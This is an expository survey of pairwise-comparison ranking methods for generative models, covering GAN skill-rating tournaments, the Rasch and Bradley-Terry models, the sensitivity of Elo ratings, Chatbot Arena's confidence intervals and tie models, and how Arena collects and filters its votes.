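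*Beyond Arrow* (2026) found at least one Condorcet cycle among language models in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. It treated measurements such as accuracy, running time and length of output as the voters, so the cycles reflect trade-offs between quality and efficiency. The search covered every combination of three measurements and three models. Three voters who rank three items at random produce a cycle once in 18 tries on average, and 30 models would form 4,060 triples, so finding at least one cycle in a subject is weak evidence of how common cycles are.

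*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) simulated populations divided at random among the six possible rankings of three responses. About 6% of these populations had cyclic majorities. But real people often agree about which responses are bad, which makes cycles less likely.

The large human datasets that Bertrand and colleagues analysed were 4.7 million chess games between strong players on the website Lichess and 1.7 million tournament games of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which experts expect cycles. Among pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, their method recovered a fully transitive game. StarCraft looked mostly transitive but less so than chess, even among pairs with more than 200 games.

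## Tournament experiments between image generators and discriminators

Chess and StarCraft players have opponents because they play a game. Some image generators have opponents too, because of the way developers train them. A generative adversarial network (GAN), a design from 2014, consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes an image, either a real one or one from the generator, and returns the probability that it is real. Training adjusts the discriminator $D$ to tell the two kinds apart, and the generator $G$ to produce images that $D$ labels as real:

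$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_x[\ln D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\ln(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

Here $x$ is a real image and $z$ is the random input. For a fixed generator, the discriminator has the same task as the classifier that Sun and colleagues proposed for reward learning, with real images as winners and generated images as losers.

Training results are a poor measure of a generator's quality. If the discriminator mislabels half of the generator's images, the images may be excellent or the discriminator may be weak. In *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem by having generators play against many discriminators and rating both sides like chess players. Other researchers had already rated programs that play Go and Dota 2, but Olsson and colleagues believed they were the first to apply skill rating to generative models.

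### Swapping discriminators between two models

An earlier method compared two GANs at a time. Im, Jiang and colleagues (2016), in *Generating images with recurrent adversarial networks*, trained two models separately and then swapped their discriminators, so that $D_1$ classified images from $G_2$ and $D_2$ classified images from $G_1$. Their generative adversarial metric uses two ratios of error rates:

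$$r_{\text{sample}} = \frac{\text{error of } D_1 \text{ on images from } G_2}{\text{error of } D_2 \text{ on images from } G_1}, \qquad r_{\text{test}} = \frac{\text{error of } D_1 \text{ on real test images}}{\text{error of } D_2 \text{ on real test images}}.$$

If $r_{\text{test}}$ is close to 1, the first model wins when $r_{\text{sample}}$ is below 1 and the second wins when it is above 1. Otherwise the result is a tie. The condition on $r_{\text{test}}$ is meant to catch a discriminator that has overfitted its training images.

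The rule does not specify how close to 1 the test ratio must be. Im and colleagues declared a winner on handwritten digits with a test ratio of 0.79. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they declared a winner with a test ratio of 1.28 and a sample ratio of 1.001, which is practically a draw. *CapsuleGAN* (2018), which used ratios of accuracies instead of errors, reported a tie on CIFAR-10 with a test ratio of 0.72 and a sample ratio of 1.0.

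A model can also win because of its discriminator. If the two generators are identical but $D_1$ is better at detecting fakes, $r_{\text{sample}}$ falls below 1 and the first model wins. The test ratio may not reveal this difference because it covers only real images. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2018) adds that pairs of discriminators with similar test performance may be hard to find, and that comparing every pair of models takes a lot of computation.

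*Generative Multi-Adversarial Networks* (2016) extended the idea by adapting the metric to models with several discriminators, and *Generative Adversarial Parallelization* (2016) extended it by swapping discriminators at random during training.

### How a tournament match works

In Olsson and colleagues' tournaments, each match has one generator and one discriminator, which can come from different GANs. The discriminator classifies a batch of generated images and a batch of real ones. Every error is a win for the generator, whether the discriminator accepts a generated image or rejects a real one. With 64 images in each batch, a discriminator that accepts 16 generated images and rejects 8 real ones gives the generator 24 wins out of 128, or 19%.

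The real images stop a discriminator from earning a high rating by labelling everything as fake. Such a discriminator would catch every generated image but reject every real one, so it would win only half the time.

Olsson and colleagues summarised the results with a tournament win rate and a skill rating. The tournament win rate is a generator's average win rate over all the discriminators it plays. The skill rating comes from Glicko-2, which also rates the discriminators. Glicko-2 normally increases the uncertainty of a player's rating while the player is inactive, but they turned this off because saved networks do not change.

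### The Rasch model

Generators never play other generators, and discriminators never play other discriminators. If $\theta_G$ is a generator's score and $\delta_D$ a discriminator's, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

$$P(G \text{ beats } D) = \sigma(\theta_G - \delta_D).$$

This has the form of the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for educational and psychological tests. In a test, $\theta$ is a pupil's ability, $\delta$ is a question's difficulty, and the formula gives the chance of a correct answer. Here the generators are the pupils and the discriminators are the questions.

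Pupils can be compared without competing directly. When two generators play the same discriminator, the difference between their log-odds of winning is $\theta_1 - \theta_2$, because the difficulty cancels. It does not cancel in Im and colleagues' swap, where each generator plays a different discriminator. On the log-odds scale, the swap measures

$$(\theta_1 - \delta_2) - (\theta_2 - \delta_1) = (\theta_1 + \delta_1) - (\theta_2 + \delta_2),$$

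which mixes the skill of each generator with that of its discriminator.

The Rasch model also implies that skill ratings are useful when generators face different opponents, because ranking by fitted score can then give a different order from ranking by win rate. If every generator plays every discriminator equally often, the two orders are the same, as in Zermelo's balanced tournaments. A teacher can likewise rank pupils by correct answers when they all take the same test.

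However, the formula cannot describe these matches exactly. If a discriminator accepts a share $f$ of a generator's images and rejects a share $e$ of real ones, the generator's win rate is $(f+e)/2$. A player that supplies real images has $f = 1-e$ and should therefore win half its games against every discriminator. Under the Rasch model, that could happen only if all the discriminators had the same rating. A generator wins more than half its games against a discriminator only if the discriminator accepts its images more often than real ones.

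In a match between a generator and a discriminator, the discriminator is both opponent and judge, so if it overlooks blurring, the generator that produced the blurred image gets a win. In preference voting, a third party chooses between two competing outputs. People vote on pairs of images in *GenAI Arena* (2024), while a model compares them in *GenArena* (2026). If either kind of judge overlooks blurring, it does so for both images.

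### One network at twenty stages of training

Olsson and colleagues ran their first tournament with a single GAN trained on photographs of house numbers. They saved 20 checkpoints, or copies of the network at different stages of training, and played each generator against each discriminator, for 400 matches.

They compared the results with two standard measures, both based on a separate network trained to recognise the digits. The classifier score is high when this network is confident about each image and its answers vary across the collection. The Fréchet distance compares the network's internal features for real and generated images:

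$$\lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

The vectors $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of the real and generated images, and $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are their covariances. A smaller distance is better.

With all 400 matches included, win rate and skill rating both tracked training progress about as well as the classifier score. After Olsson and colleagues removed the matches between checkpoints from distant stages of training, win rate was no longer informative, but skill rating still showed the generator improving.

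An invented example shows why. Suppose that generators and discriminators both gain one point of score between checkpoints, that $\theta = \delta$ at each checkpoint, and that each generator plays only the discriminators from the previous, current and next checkpoints. A generator in the middle of the run wins 73%, 50% and 27% of these games, respectively, so every such generator averages 50%. But against the discriminator from its own checkpoint, a generator wins 50% of games, while the generator from the previous checkpoint wins only 27%. Their odds differ by a factor of 2.7, which puts the later generator 174 Elo points ahead.

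The experiment shows that ratings still work when an evaluator omits many of the matches, including some of the most informative ones, which are those between early generators and late discriminators. Olsson and colleagues left open how many matches can safely be omitted.

A rising rating within one training run is weaker evidence that the images look better, because the discriminators judging them all come from that run, and training pushes the generator towards whatever these discriminators fail to detect.

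### Drawings of apples

Classifier scores and Fréchet distances need a network with suitable features, which may not exist for unusual data. To test such a case, Olsson and colleagues trained a GAN on 70,000 hand-drawn apples but still computed both measures with the network trained on house numbers.

"Skill Rating for Generative Models" reports that, judged by eye, the generator's drawings improved throughout training. The classifier score was highest for the untrained generator and mostly fell afterwards. The Fréchet distance improved until step 1,300 and then levelled off, while the skill rating kept rising. This supports using skill ratings when no suitable network is available, although the other two measures might have done better with a network trained on drawings.

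### Six different models

A larger tournament compared five GANs and PixelCNN++, which generates an image one pixel at a time. The GANs differed in their loss functions and architectures. Two were conditional, meaning they used the digit labels during training. Their discriminators could not take part because they needed a label for each image, and the researchers had no labels for images from other models.

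This left 60 discriminators. Against them played 100 generator checkpoints, PixelCNN++ and a player that supplied real images, for 6,120 matches in total. The three measures disagreed mainly about two models:

| Measure | Conditional GAN whose discriminator also classifies digits | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| Skill rating | Just below real images and above all other models | Above the Wasserstein and feature-matching GANs |
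| Classifier score | Above real images | Below both of these GANs |
| Fréchet distance | Below the ordinary GAN and the other conditional GAN | Above both of these GANs |

The classifier score rewards digits that are easy to recognise, which may favour the conditional GAN in the table. Olsson and colleagues thought the skill ratings came closest to their own impression of image quality, but called this judgement anecdotal and reported no systematic test with human raters. They also thought either position for PixelCNN++ was defensible, since its images tended to be blurry and those of the two GANs wobbly.

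Real images ranked first, as they should, but only narrowly. They had led by much more in an earlier version of the experiment, which used differently trained discriminators. Olsson and colleagues suspected that the newer discriminators were worse at distinguishing real images from generated ones.

Calculating Elo gaps from win rates supports this explanation. Real images win about 50% of the time against any discriminator. If a generator wins 45% of the time against a weak discriminator and 20% against a stronger one, it trails real images by 35 Elo points in the first case and 241 in the second. The rating gap therefore depends heavily on which discriminators take part, whereas under the Rasch model it would be the same for every discriminator.

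### When discriminators stop being useful judges

A discriminator learns to separate real images from those of the generator it trains with. Once that generator is nearly perfect, the discriminator has little left to learn from. Olsson and colleagues tested this case by training a generator to reproduce a 50-dimensional normal distribution, a task simple enough that its output could be checked against the true distribution. The generator could do this almost perfectly by step 8,000, and from then on its discriminators were no longer useful for judging even earlier, worse generators.

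Olsson and colleagues addressed this by using discriminators from a Chekhov GAN, which trains each network against several past versions of its opponent. These discriminators could still recognise the output of older generators after their own opponent had become nearly perfect. Ratings based on them matched the true error of the original generator more closely than ratings based on its own discriminators. The generator did not need retraining, but the evaluator had to notice the problem and find better discriminators. Olsson and colleagues concluded that "blind trust in the method is not warranted".

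They also rated real house-number images that they had distorted in six ways, each at nine strengths. Stronger darkening and lightening lowered the rating more. Blurring had little effect, perhaps because many of the original photographs are blurry. Random noise produced extremely low ratings at every strength, and the lowest at medium strength. Black rectangles lowered the rating most when they were few and small. When they covered the whole image, its rating was only slightly lower than that of the lightened images.

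These results are a serious problem for ratings of unfamiliar generators. A discriminator is trained only to decide whether an image looks more like the real ones or the fakes it has seen, so its training doesn't determine how it should classify a black rectangle. Noise probably scores badly because GANs produce similar noise early in training. Olsson and colleagues suggested instead using discriminators that measure an image's distance from the real data.

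Im and colleagues found that a discriminator could reject images that people might like. One of their discriminators misclassified only 10.6% of the images from DRAW, a different kind of generator, as real, although the researchers thought the images looked very nice. They suspected that DRAW produced smooth digits without capturing all the statistics of real handwriting.

Tournaments of this kind also fail to detect low diversity. Each game involves a single image, so a generator that produced the same convincing house number every time could earn a high rating. Olsson and colleagues proposed judging whole batches of images instead.

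### Reproducing a rating

As on any leaderboard, the ratings are relative to the pool, so another laboratory needs the same generators and discriminators to reproduce them. Adding one GAN to a tournament of $N$ models could take up to $2N$ new matches, since its generator and discriminator may each have to play every existing opponent. Olsson and colleagues expected that fewer would be enough in practice.

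They still considered the method more reproducible than human evaluation, because raters differ so much. They cite an earlier study in which the researcher Alec Radford could identify GAN images almost perfectly, while the same images fooled many paid online workers. They proposed letting people play as discriminators and receive their own ratings. In the Rasch model, Radford would correspond to a difficult test question, and a generator's rating would account for who had judged it.

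### Skill rating as evolutionary fitness

*Using Skill Rating as Fitness on the Evolution of GANs* (Costa, Lourenço and colleagues, 2020) uses ratings to select networks in an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm keeps ten generators and ten discriminators, trains each generator with each discriminator, and makes modified copies of the fittest of each kind. Earlier versions measured a generator's fitness by Fréchet distance and a discriminator's by its training loss. The paper replaces both measures with Glicko-2 ratings, which the copies inherit from their parents.

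After 50 generations on house numbers, the best generators had these average Fréchet distances over five runs:

| Method | Fréchet distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Evolution guided by Fréchet distance | 111.7 ± 22.1 |
| Ordinary GAN without evolution | 119.0 ± 10.1 |
| Evolution guided by skill rating | 135.1 ± 9.8 |
| Random search | 148.9 ± 30.7 |

Skill rating did worse than the ordinary GAN. It did better than random search on average, but the results of random search varied too much for five runs to establish a difference. The comparison also favours the version guided by Fréchet distance, because it selected networks on the same measure used to judge the results. On handwritten digits, an easier task, the two kinds of fitness performed about equally well.

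The correlation between ratings and Fréchet distances was −0.80 on house numbers and −0.96 on handwritten digits, where a negative value means agreement. Since both measures tend to improve as evolution proceeds, strong correlations over time do not show that ratings can distinguish good networks from bad ones within a generation. Costa and colleagues found that bad networks sometimes received ratings that were too high. The ratings took less computation than Fréchet distances because they used 64 generated images per match instead of 2,048 and needed no outside network.

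Wins can also form cycles, in which case selection may keep returning to similar networks without improving them. Costa and colleagues suggested adding matches against the best networks of earlier generations but did not test this.

### Later work

Zhou and Xu (2020), in *Learning to Compare for Better Training and Evaluation*, applied Olsson and colleagues' Glicko-2 method to models that write stories and dialogue. They objected that skill rating is designed for two players of the same kind, so matches between generators and discriminators only approximate it. Such matches are not a problem in themselves, since the Rasch model rates test-takers against questions in the same way. The greater difficulty is that discriminators may be unreliable on samples unlike those they were trained on.

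Zhou and Xu returned to the usual arrangement, in which a separate network compares two texts and can rate them as tied. They also measured how well their ratings agreed with human judgments, which Olsson and colleagues had not done. The rank correlation between their ratings and human scores was 0.61 for stories and 0.76 for dialogue, compared with 0.10 and 0.22 for BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference text. Without ties, the correlation for dialogue fell to 0.56.

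Other papers also rate different kinds of players against each other. *Countering Malicious DeepFakes* (2021) ranks methods of producing fake images and video by Elo ratings from battles with detectors. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) rate a program that diagnoses database faults against one that creates them. They use Glicko-2 but trace the idea to Elo evaluations of language models.

Leaderboards for language models seem to have developed separately from this work. The 2024 paper on Chatbot Arena cites Bai et al. and Boubdir et al., not the GAN tournaments, for earlier uses of Elo on language models.

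## Simulations and re-analyses of recorded votes

The correct ranking is rarely known in a tournament between real networks. Olsson and colleagues had one to check against only when their generator was copying a known normal distribution. In a simulation, researchers choose the true win rates, generate votes from them, and check whether the ratings recover the right order. In a re-analysis, they take votes that people have already cast and vary, for example, the order of the votes, the formula, or which votes to include.

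Simulations and re-analyses of recorded votes test how an estimator behaves and how sensitive a ranking is to the data, but they cannot show whether votes track quality. If voters reliably preferred confident but incorrect answers, a good estimator would recover that preference and rank the wrong model first.

### The order of the votes and the step size

In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 votes between two models, with one model winning each vote at a fixed probability such as 51%, 55% or 60%. They rated the models with online Elo, starting both at 1400. They then reshuffled the votes and reran Elo, averaging the ratings over as many as 10,000 orders.

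When model A won at least 60% of the time, a single ordering of the matches was enough to give stable ratings. Near 50%, the two ratings kept crossing, and the weaker model could finish ahead. Raising the step size $K$ from 1 towards 64 made single runs less reliable. Average ratings stabilized after about 100 orderings, and with averaging, a large $K$ helped because the ratings separated faster.

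The theory of online Elo predicts this problem. A win rate of 51% corresponds to a gap of 7 Elo points, while a single run at $K = 16$ fluctuates by about 53 points. Averaging over orders removes that noise, but not the uncertainty from having only 1,000 votes. The standard error of the gap is about 11 points, and in roughly a quarter of such samples the weaker model wins most of the votes, which reshuffling cannot correct. Boubdir and colleagues' error bars measure only the variation between orders, so they make the ratings look more certain than they are.

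### Three models in a chain

Boubdir and colleagues also tested whether Elo ranks three models correctly when A plays B and B plays C, but A never plays C. The table shows the order that online Elo produced in each test. The correct order is always A, B, C.

| A beats B | B beats C | $K=1$, one order | $K=1$, 100 orders | $K=16$, one order | $K=16$, 100 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
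| 75% | 51% | A, C, B | A, C, B | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 51% | 75% | B, A, C | B, A, C | B, A, C | A, B, C |
| 54% | 51% | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, C, B | A, B, C |

Six of the 16 rankings are wrong. A finished above C in all 16 tests, and every error swapped two models that had been compared directly and were almost equal. The simulated preferences could not have contained a cycle, because A and C were never compared, and the Bradley-Terry model fits any such chain exactly. The errors came from the online update, so Boubdir and colleagues' conclusion that Elo does not guarantee transitivity is misleading.

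At $K = 1$, the update was too slow. In the third row, B gains points from C from the start, but A can gain points only from its games with B. If every update took its expected value, B would lead A by nearly 30 points after a few hundred games per pair and would still lead by about 15 after 1,000. Averaging over orders doesn't help, because the update is equally slow in every order.

Boubdir and colleagues then tested Elo on human votes on responses to 400 prompts, leaving out ties. Flan-T5-XXL beat the smaller Flan-T5-XL in 64% of votes, and Elo ranked the two consistently at every setting. Dolly-v2-7B beat Dolly-v2-12B in only 51%, and their order depended on the settings when the researchers used a single sequence of votes. We don't know which Dolly model is better. With one vote per prompt, the standard error of that 51% would be at least 2.5 percentage points.

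The paper recommends averaging ratings over at least 100 orders of the matches, using a small $K$ for closely matched models and a larger one for models that clearly differ, and not assuming transitivity. The advice on $K$ is hard to apply to a leaderboard, which usually contains both close and distant pairs. For frozen models, a batch fit avoids the need to choose $K$.

### Testing the confidence intervals

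Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena: An Open Platform for Evaluating LLMs by Human Preference*, tested the reliability of confidence intervals from a batch fit by drawing true scores at random, simulating votes from the Bradley-Terry model, and counting how often the intervals contained the true scores. Over 20 trials, coverage stayed close to the intended level regardless of the number of models, although adding models made the intervals wider.

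This was a fairly easy test. All the true scores lay between 0 and 1, so the best and worst models were never more than 174 Elo points apart, compared with 311 on the first leaderboard. The simulated votes also followed the Bradley-Terry model. The test therefore gives little evidence about how sandwich intervals perform when the model is wrong, which is the situation they are designed for.

Chiang and colleagues also replayed 213,576 real votes. Nobody knows the true scores behind real votes, so a replay cannot measure coverage, but it can show how much an interval widens when it has to support a ranking. If each of 50 models has its own 95% interval, two or three of those intervals will miss on average. A model's rank depends on every other model's score, so Chiang and colleagues calculated wider intervals that contain all the true scores at once with 95% probability. They then defined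 an approximate rank:

$$R_m = 1 + \text{the number of models whose whole interval lies above the interval of } m.$$

With the wider intervals, there is at most a 5% chance that any model gets a worse rank than it deserves. The guarantee doesn't cover ranks that are better than deserved. A new model with few votes has a wide interval, so it can share a high rank because there are not yet enough votes to show that it is worse.

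### Choosing which pairs to show

A site that controls its pairings can look for the most informative ones. If a pair has had $n$ votes and the estimated spread of its results is $s$, Chiang and colleagues show it with probability proportional to

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} - \frac{s}{\sqrt{n+1}} \approx \frac{s}{2n^{3/2}}.$$

A pair's chance of appearing is proportional to how much one more vote would narrow its interval. A pair with four times as many votes as another, and the same spread, is about one-eighth as likely to appear.

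To test the adaptive rule, they fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the 213,576 votes and simulated new votes from those scores. Estimating the win matrix, which lists the win rate for every pair, to a precision of 0.2 took 6,800 votes with random pairing and 4,400 with the rule, or 35% fewer. Estimating the scores to a precision of 0.3, or 52 Elo points, took 17,200 votes with random pairing and 16,400 with the rule, or 5% fewer.

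The difference probably arises because the rule targets the win matrix. Only votes between two models help to estimate their entry in the matrix, so it stays uncertain if the pair gets few votes. Scores combine evidence across pairs, so it matters less which pair gets the next vote. The saving for a leaderboard that publishes scores should therefore be closer to the smaller figure. The simulated voters followed the Bradley-Terry model, so the test doesn't show how the rule would perform on preferences that don't fit it.

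### How few votes can change the leader

An analyst can also keep the formula fixed and remove votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top of a ranking. Testing every set was infeasible, since 57,477 votes form about 1.65 billion pairs alone, so they estimated the effect of each vote separately.

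The estimate uses the same quantities as the sandwich formula. At the fitted scores $\hat\theta$, the gradients of the $T$ votes add up to zero. Removing vote $t$ upsets this balance, and the scores move to restore it:

$$\hat\theta_{-t} - \hat\theta \approx -\frac{1}{T}\,H^{-1} g_t(\hat\theta).$$

The gradient $g_t$ is larger when the result is more surprising. If the favourite had a 95% chance of winning, its entry in the gradient is 0.05 after a win and −0.95 after a loss, which is 19 times as large in magnitude. The most influential votes on a leading model therefore tend to be its losses to weak opponents.

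To try to move model $j$ above model $i$, Huang and colleagues calculate how much each vote contributes to $\theta_i - \theta_j$, remove the votes that contribute most to $i$'s lead, and refit the scores from scratch. To try to change the top five, they start with the closest pair with one model inside it and one outside, then move to more distant pairs if necessary. The whole check took less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

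The refit confirms every reported change, so there are no false positives. However, the method adds up the separate effects of votes, so it can miss a set that matters only in combination. The true minimum may therefore be smaller than the numbers in the table.

| Record | Judge | Comparisons | Removed to change the leader | Removed to change the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
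| NBA basketball | Game results | 109,892 | 17 (0.015%) | – |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 49,938 | 9 (0.018%) | 75 (0.15%) |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) |
| WebDev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) |
| MT-Bench | Language model | 2,400 | 40 (1.7%) | 40 (1.7%) |
| ATP tennis | Match results | 278 | 6 (2.2%) | – |
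| MT-Bench | People | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) | 92 (2.7%) |

The last column uses approximate ranks from bootstrap intervals, so several models can share first place. Any model joining or leaving that group counts as a change, which may be why Search Arena needs fewer removals on this measure.

#### Two votes out of 57,477

Two votes on Chatbot Arena decided which of two preview versions of GPT-4 ranked first. In one, a voter who wanted to package Python classes preferred the response from Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model. In the other, a student looking for C++ projects preferred StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of responses to GPT-5.1, which favoured the GPT-4 response each time. They suggest the two votes were outliers.

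The lead must have been very small, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model has 4,000 votes and an average $P(1-P)$ of 0.2, and the other models' scores are held fixed. The total curvature is 800, so removing a loss that had a 5% chance of happening raises the model's score by $0.95/800$ in log-odds, or about 0.2 Elo points. Removing two such votes could reverse only a lead of less than half a point, while the standard error of the model's score would be about 6 points. The two-vote result is therefore mostly evidence of a near-tie, which the confidence intervals would also have shown.

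Routinely deleting upsets because they look wrong would be a mistake. They are part of the evidence about how often a strong model fails, and removing them would inflate the top models' ratings.

#### Why narrow intervals don't rule this out

The results in the last column are harder to dismiss because those ranks already allow for sampling error. In WebDev Arena, the leading model's interval lay above all the others, but after removing 1.5% of the votes, it was no longer alone in first place.

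Suppose, for example, that A beats B in 51% of votes. Removing slightly more than 2% of the votes, all of them wins for A, puts B ahead, whether there are 1,000 votes or a million. The 95% confidence interval for the win rate, however, shrinks from about ±3.1 percentage points with 1,000 votes to ±0.1 with a million. At a million votes, sampling error can't plausibly explain A's lead, but removing the same share of votes still reverses it. The confidence interval measures how much the result would vary if the votes were collected at random, while the removal test measures the effect of dropping the votes that most influence the ranking.

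Removing votes at random is far less likely to change the leader. Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the votes 100 times for each record. The leader changed in 23% of trials for Chatbot Arena's human votes and in none for the other eight records. Deleting 0.1% changed Chatbot Arena's leader in 3% of trials. The removal test is therefore most relevant when errors might favour one model, for instance if a few people voted carelessly or dishonestly.

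#### Why some rankings are sturdier

Some rankings are more fragile than others largely because the gaps between their competitors are smaller. When Huang and colleagues excluded every Chatbot Arena vote involving the second-placed model, they had to remove 38 of the remaining votes to change the leader, and 63 when they excluded the second- to fifth-placed models. NBA teams are also closely matched at the top, and their ranking was nearly as fragile as Chatbot Arena's, so the problem is not specific to language models or crowdsourced votes.

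Of the language-model records, MT-Bench, a set of 80 difficult questions with follow-ups, had the most robust ranking. Huang and colleagues think this is probably due to its expert judges and carefully written questions. The experts can't fully explain it, because the ranking also held up well when a language model did the judging. MT-Bench also compared only six models, and large differences between them would also make the ranking robust.

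Rankings based on human votes were not consistently more fragile than those based on a model judge's votes. On Chatbot Arena, changing the leader required removing fewer votes when the judges were human, but changing the top three required removing 29 human votes, compared with 24 from the model judge. With either kind of judge, removing a single vote could change the top ten.

Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are, using prompts that separate the models better, and checking the quality of votes. Readers could also treat models near the top as tied when their intervals overlap, which requires no new data.

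### Ties that differ from pair to pair

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* re-analysed about 1.37 million votes on 129 chatbots, 20% of them ties. It found that the usual tie models were too rigid. The Rao–Kupper model has one threshold, $\ln\kappa$, for every pair, and Davidson's model has one $\nu$. The proposed extension gives each pair its own value. For Rao–Kupper it is

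$$\ln \kappa_{ij} = g_i \cdot f_j + g_j \cdot f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is a list of fixed numbers for chatbot $i$ and $g_i$ is an equally long list that the analyst fits to the votes. With ten numbers per chatbot, the extended model has 1,290 tie parameters in place of one.

The test was to fit the models to 90% of the votes and predict the rest. The errors below are root-mean-square differences between the predicted and actual counts of wins, losses and ties, with more weight on pairs that were compared often.

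| Fitted tie numbers | Rao–Kupper error | Davidson error |
|---|---|---|
| One for all pairs | 52.8 | 54.3 |
| 1 per chatbot | 57.0 | 37.8 |
| 10 per chatbot | 32.7 | 34.2 |
| 20 per chatbot | 53.0 | 59.1 |

Using ten numbers per chatbot reduced the error by almost 40%, but with 20, overfitting erased the whole gain. The improvement is also much smaller than the reduction of "two orders of magnitude" that *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* reports for ties. Measured pair by pair, the error for ties alone fell by a factor of about six on the votes used for fitting and about two on held-out votes. On a second measure, which weights all pairs equally, the Rao–Kupper model with ten numbers did not improve, and Davidson's improved only modestly. The gain therefore seems to come mainly from pairs with many votes.

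The same work added a covariance term based on Thurstone's original theory. The resulting model divides each score difference by the spread of that difference, $\sqrt{s_{ij}}$, which can vary between pairs. A comparison between two chatbots that tend to do well on the same prompts can therefore be more predictable than one between two chatbots whose performances vary independently.

For the Bradley-Terry model with ties counted as half-wins, the fullest covariance term cut the error from 29.7 to 17.4 on the votes used for fitting, but only from 27.4 to 27.1 on held-out votes. Covariance affected the rankings more than the treatment of ties did. The best chatbots kept similar positions under all 12 methods compared, while lower-ranked ones moved more. Because the covariance term hardly improved predictions, a change in rank that it causes is weak evidence that the old rank was wrong.

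### Whether a tie means equal skill

Tie rates may vary between pairs partly because ties depend on the prompt. Two chatbots of very different ability can both name the capital of France. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* tested this idea with Elo, Glicko-2, TrueSkill and an online version of Bradley-Terry on three sets of Arena votes: 106,000 on text, 24,000 on search and 30,000 on images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were ties.

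Each system went through the votes in order, predicting each result before updating its ratings. It predicted a tie when the two models' expected chances of winning were close enough. The researchers repeated the test without updating the ratings after ties, but still counted ties when measuring accuracy.

Skipping those updates improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of system and dataset. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for online Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. The absolute gains were small. On the image votes, Elo's accuracy rose from 42.8% to 45.1%, and Glicko-2's from 46.9% to 47.0%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so using less data does not explain the result.

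Elo was a median of 3.6 percentage points less accurate than the other three systems. Its formula for wins and losses can't be the cause, because online Bradley-Terry uses the same formula in different units. The two can differ only in step size and in how they handle ties. Online Bradley-Terry treats a tie as a win and a loss together, which moves the ratings twice as far as Elo's half-win at the same step size. None of the four systems was a batch fit, so the experiment does not show whether a leaderboard that uses a batch fit should drop ties.

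The researchers then asked GPT-4.1 to rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5. Ties were 37% more likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. Most other ratings made no clear difference, although the most subjective prompts produced fewer ties.

By contrast, the gap between the two models' ratings had little effect. Ties were less likely only among the 10% of votes with the largest gaps, and only by 4% to 11%. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* takes this as evidence that ties depend more on the prompt than on the models being equally able. But Davidson's model also predicts a weak effect when ratings are close. If equal models tie 35% of the time, it gives a tie rate of 34% at a gap of 100 Elo points, about 31.5% at 200 and 24% at 400. The flat pattern is therefore compatible with Davidson's model if most of the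 gaps were under 200 points. The higher tie rate on easy and objective questions is stronger evidence that the prompt matters.

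## A deployed leaderboard: Arena's votes, scores and audits

Most of the votes in those re-analyses came from one website, Arena. Its staff decide which models to pair, which votes to count and what the fit corrects for, and they have revised all three since 2023. Scores from different years therefore don't measure quite the same thing, even apart from changes in the pool of models.

| Date | Change |
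|---|---|
| May 2023 | First leaderboard, with online Elo |
| December 2023 | Batch Bradley-Terry fit replaces online Elo |
| August 2024 | Style control |
| July 2025 | Stricter removal of repeated prompts, new weights, faster confidence intervals |
| September 2025 | Filter for anomalous voters, "preliminary" tag for some new models |
| Late 2025 | Rank spreads, open-source ranking code (Arena-Rank) |
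| May 2026 | Votes from converted one-model chats, two more bias corrections |
| June 2026 | Agent leaderboard without pairwise votes |
| July 2026 | Factuality adjustment |
| November 2026 | New definitions for the agent leaderboard |

### From a prompt to a counted vote

A visitor types a prompt, and two anonymous models answer it. The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing a winner, calling a tie or marking both responses as bad. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking. Visitors can also pick two models by name and compare them, but Arena keeps those votes for research.

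Since March 2026, the site has also turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. The rankings first included votes from these battles in May, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). These battles include earlier conversation and involve longer queries, harder prompts and more coding, so counting their votes changes the mix of tasks the scores are based on.

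Arena then discards some of the votes. It counts only a limited number of votes for each prompt among the most frequent 0.5%, which prevents a popular riddle from supplying thousands of comparisons. This removes about 10% of all votes. Arena also uses a language model to find conversations in which the visitor tried to make a model reveal its identity, and those account for less than 4%.

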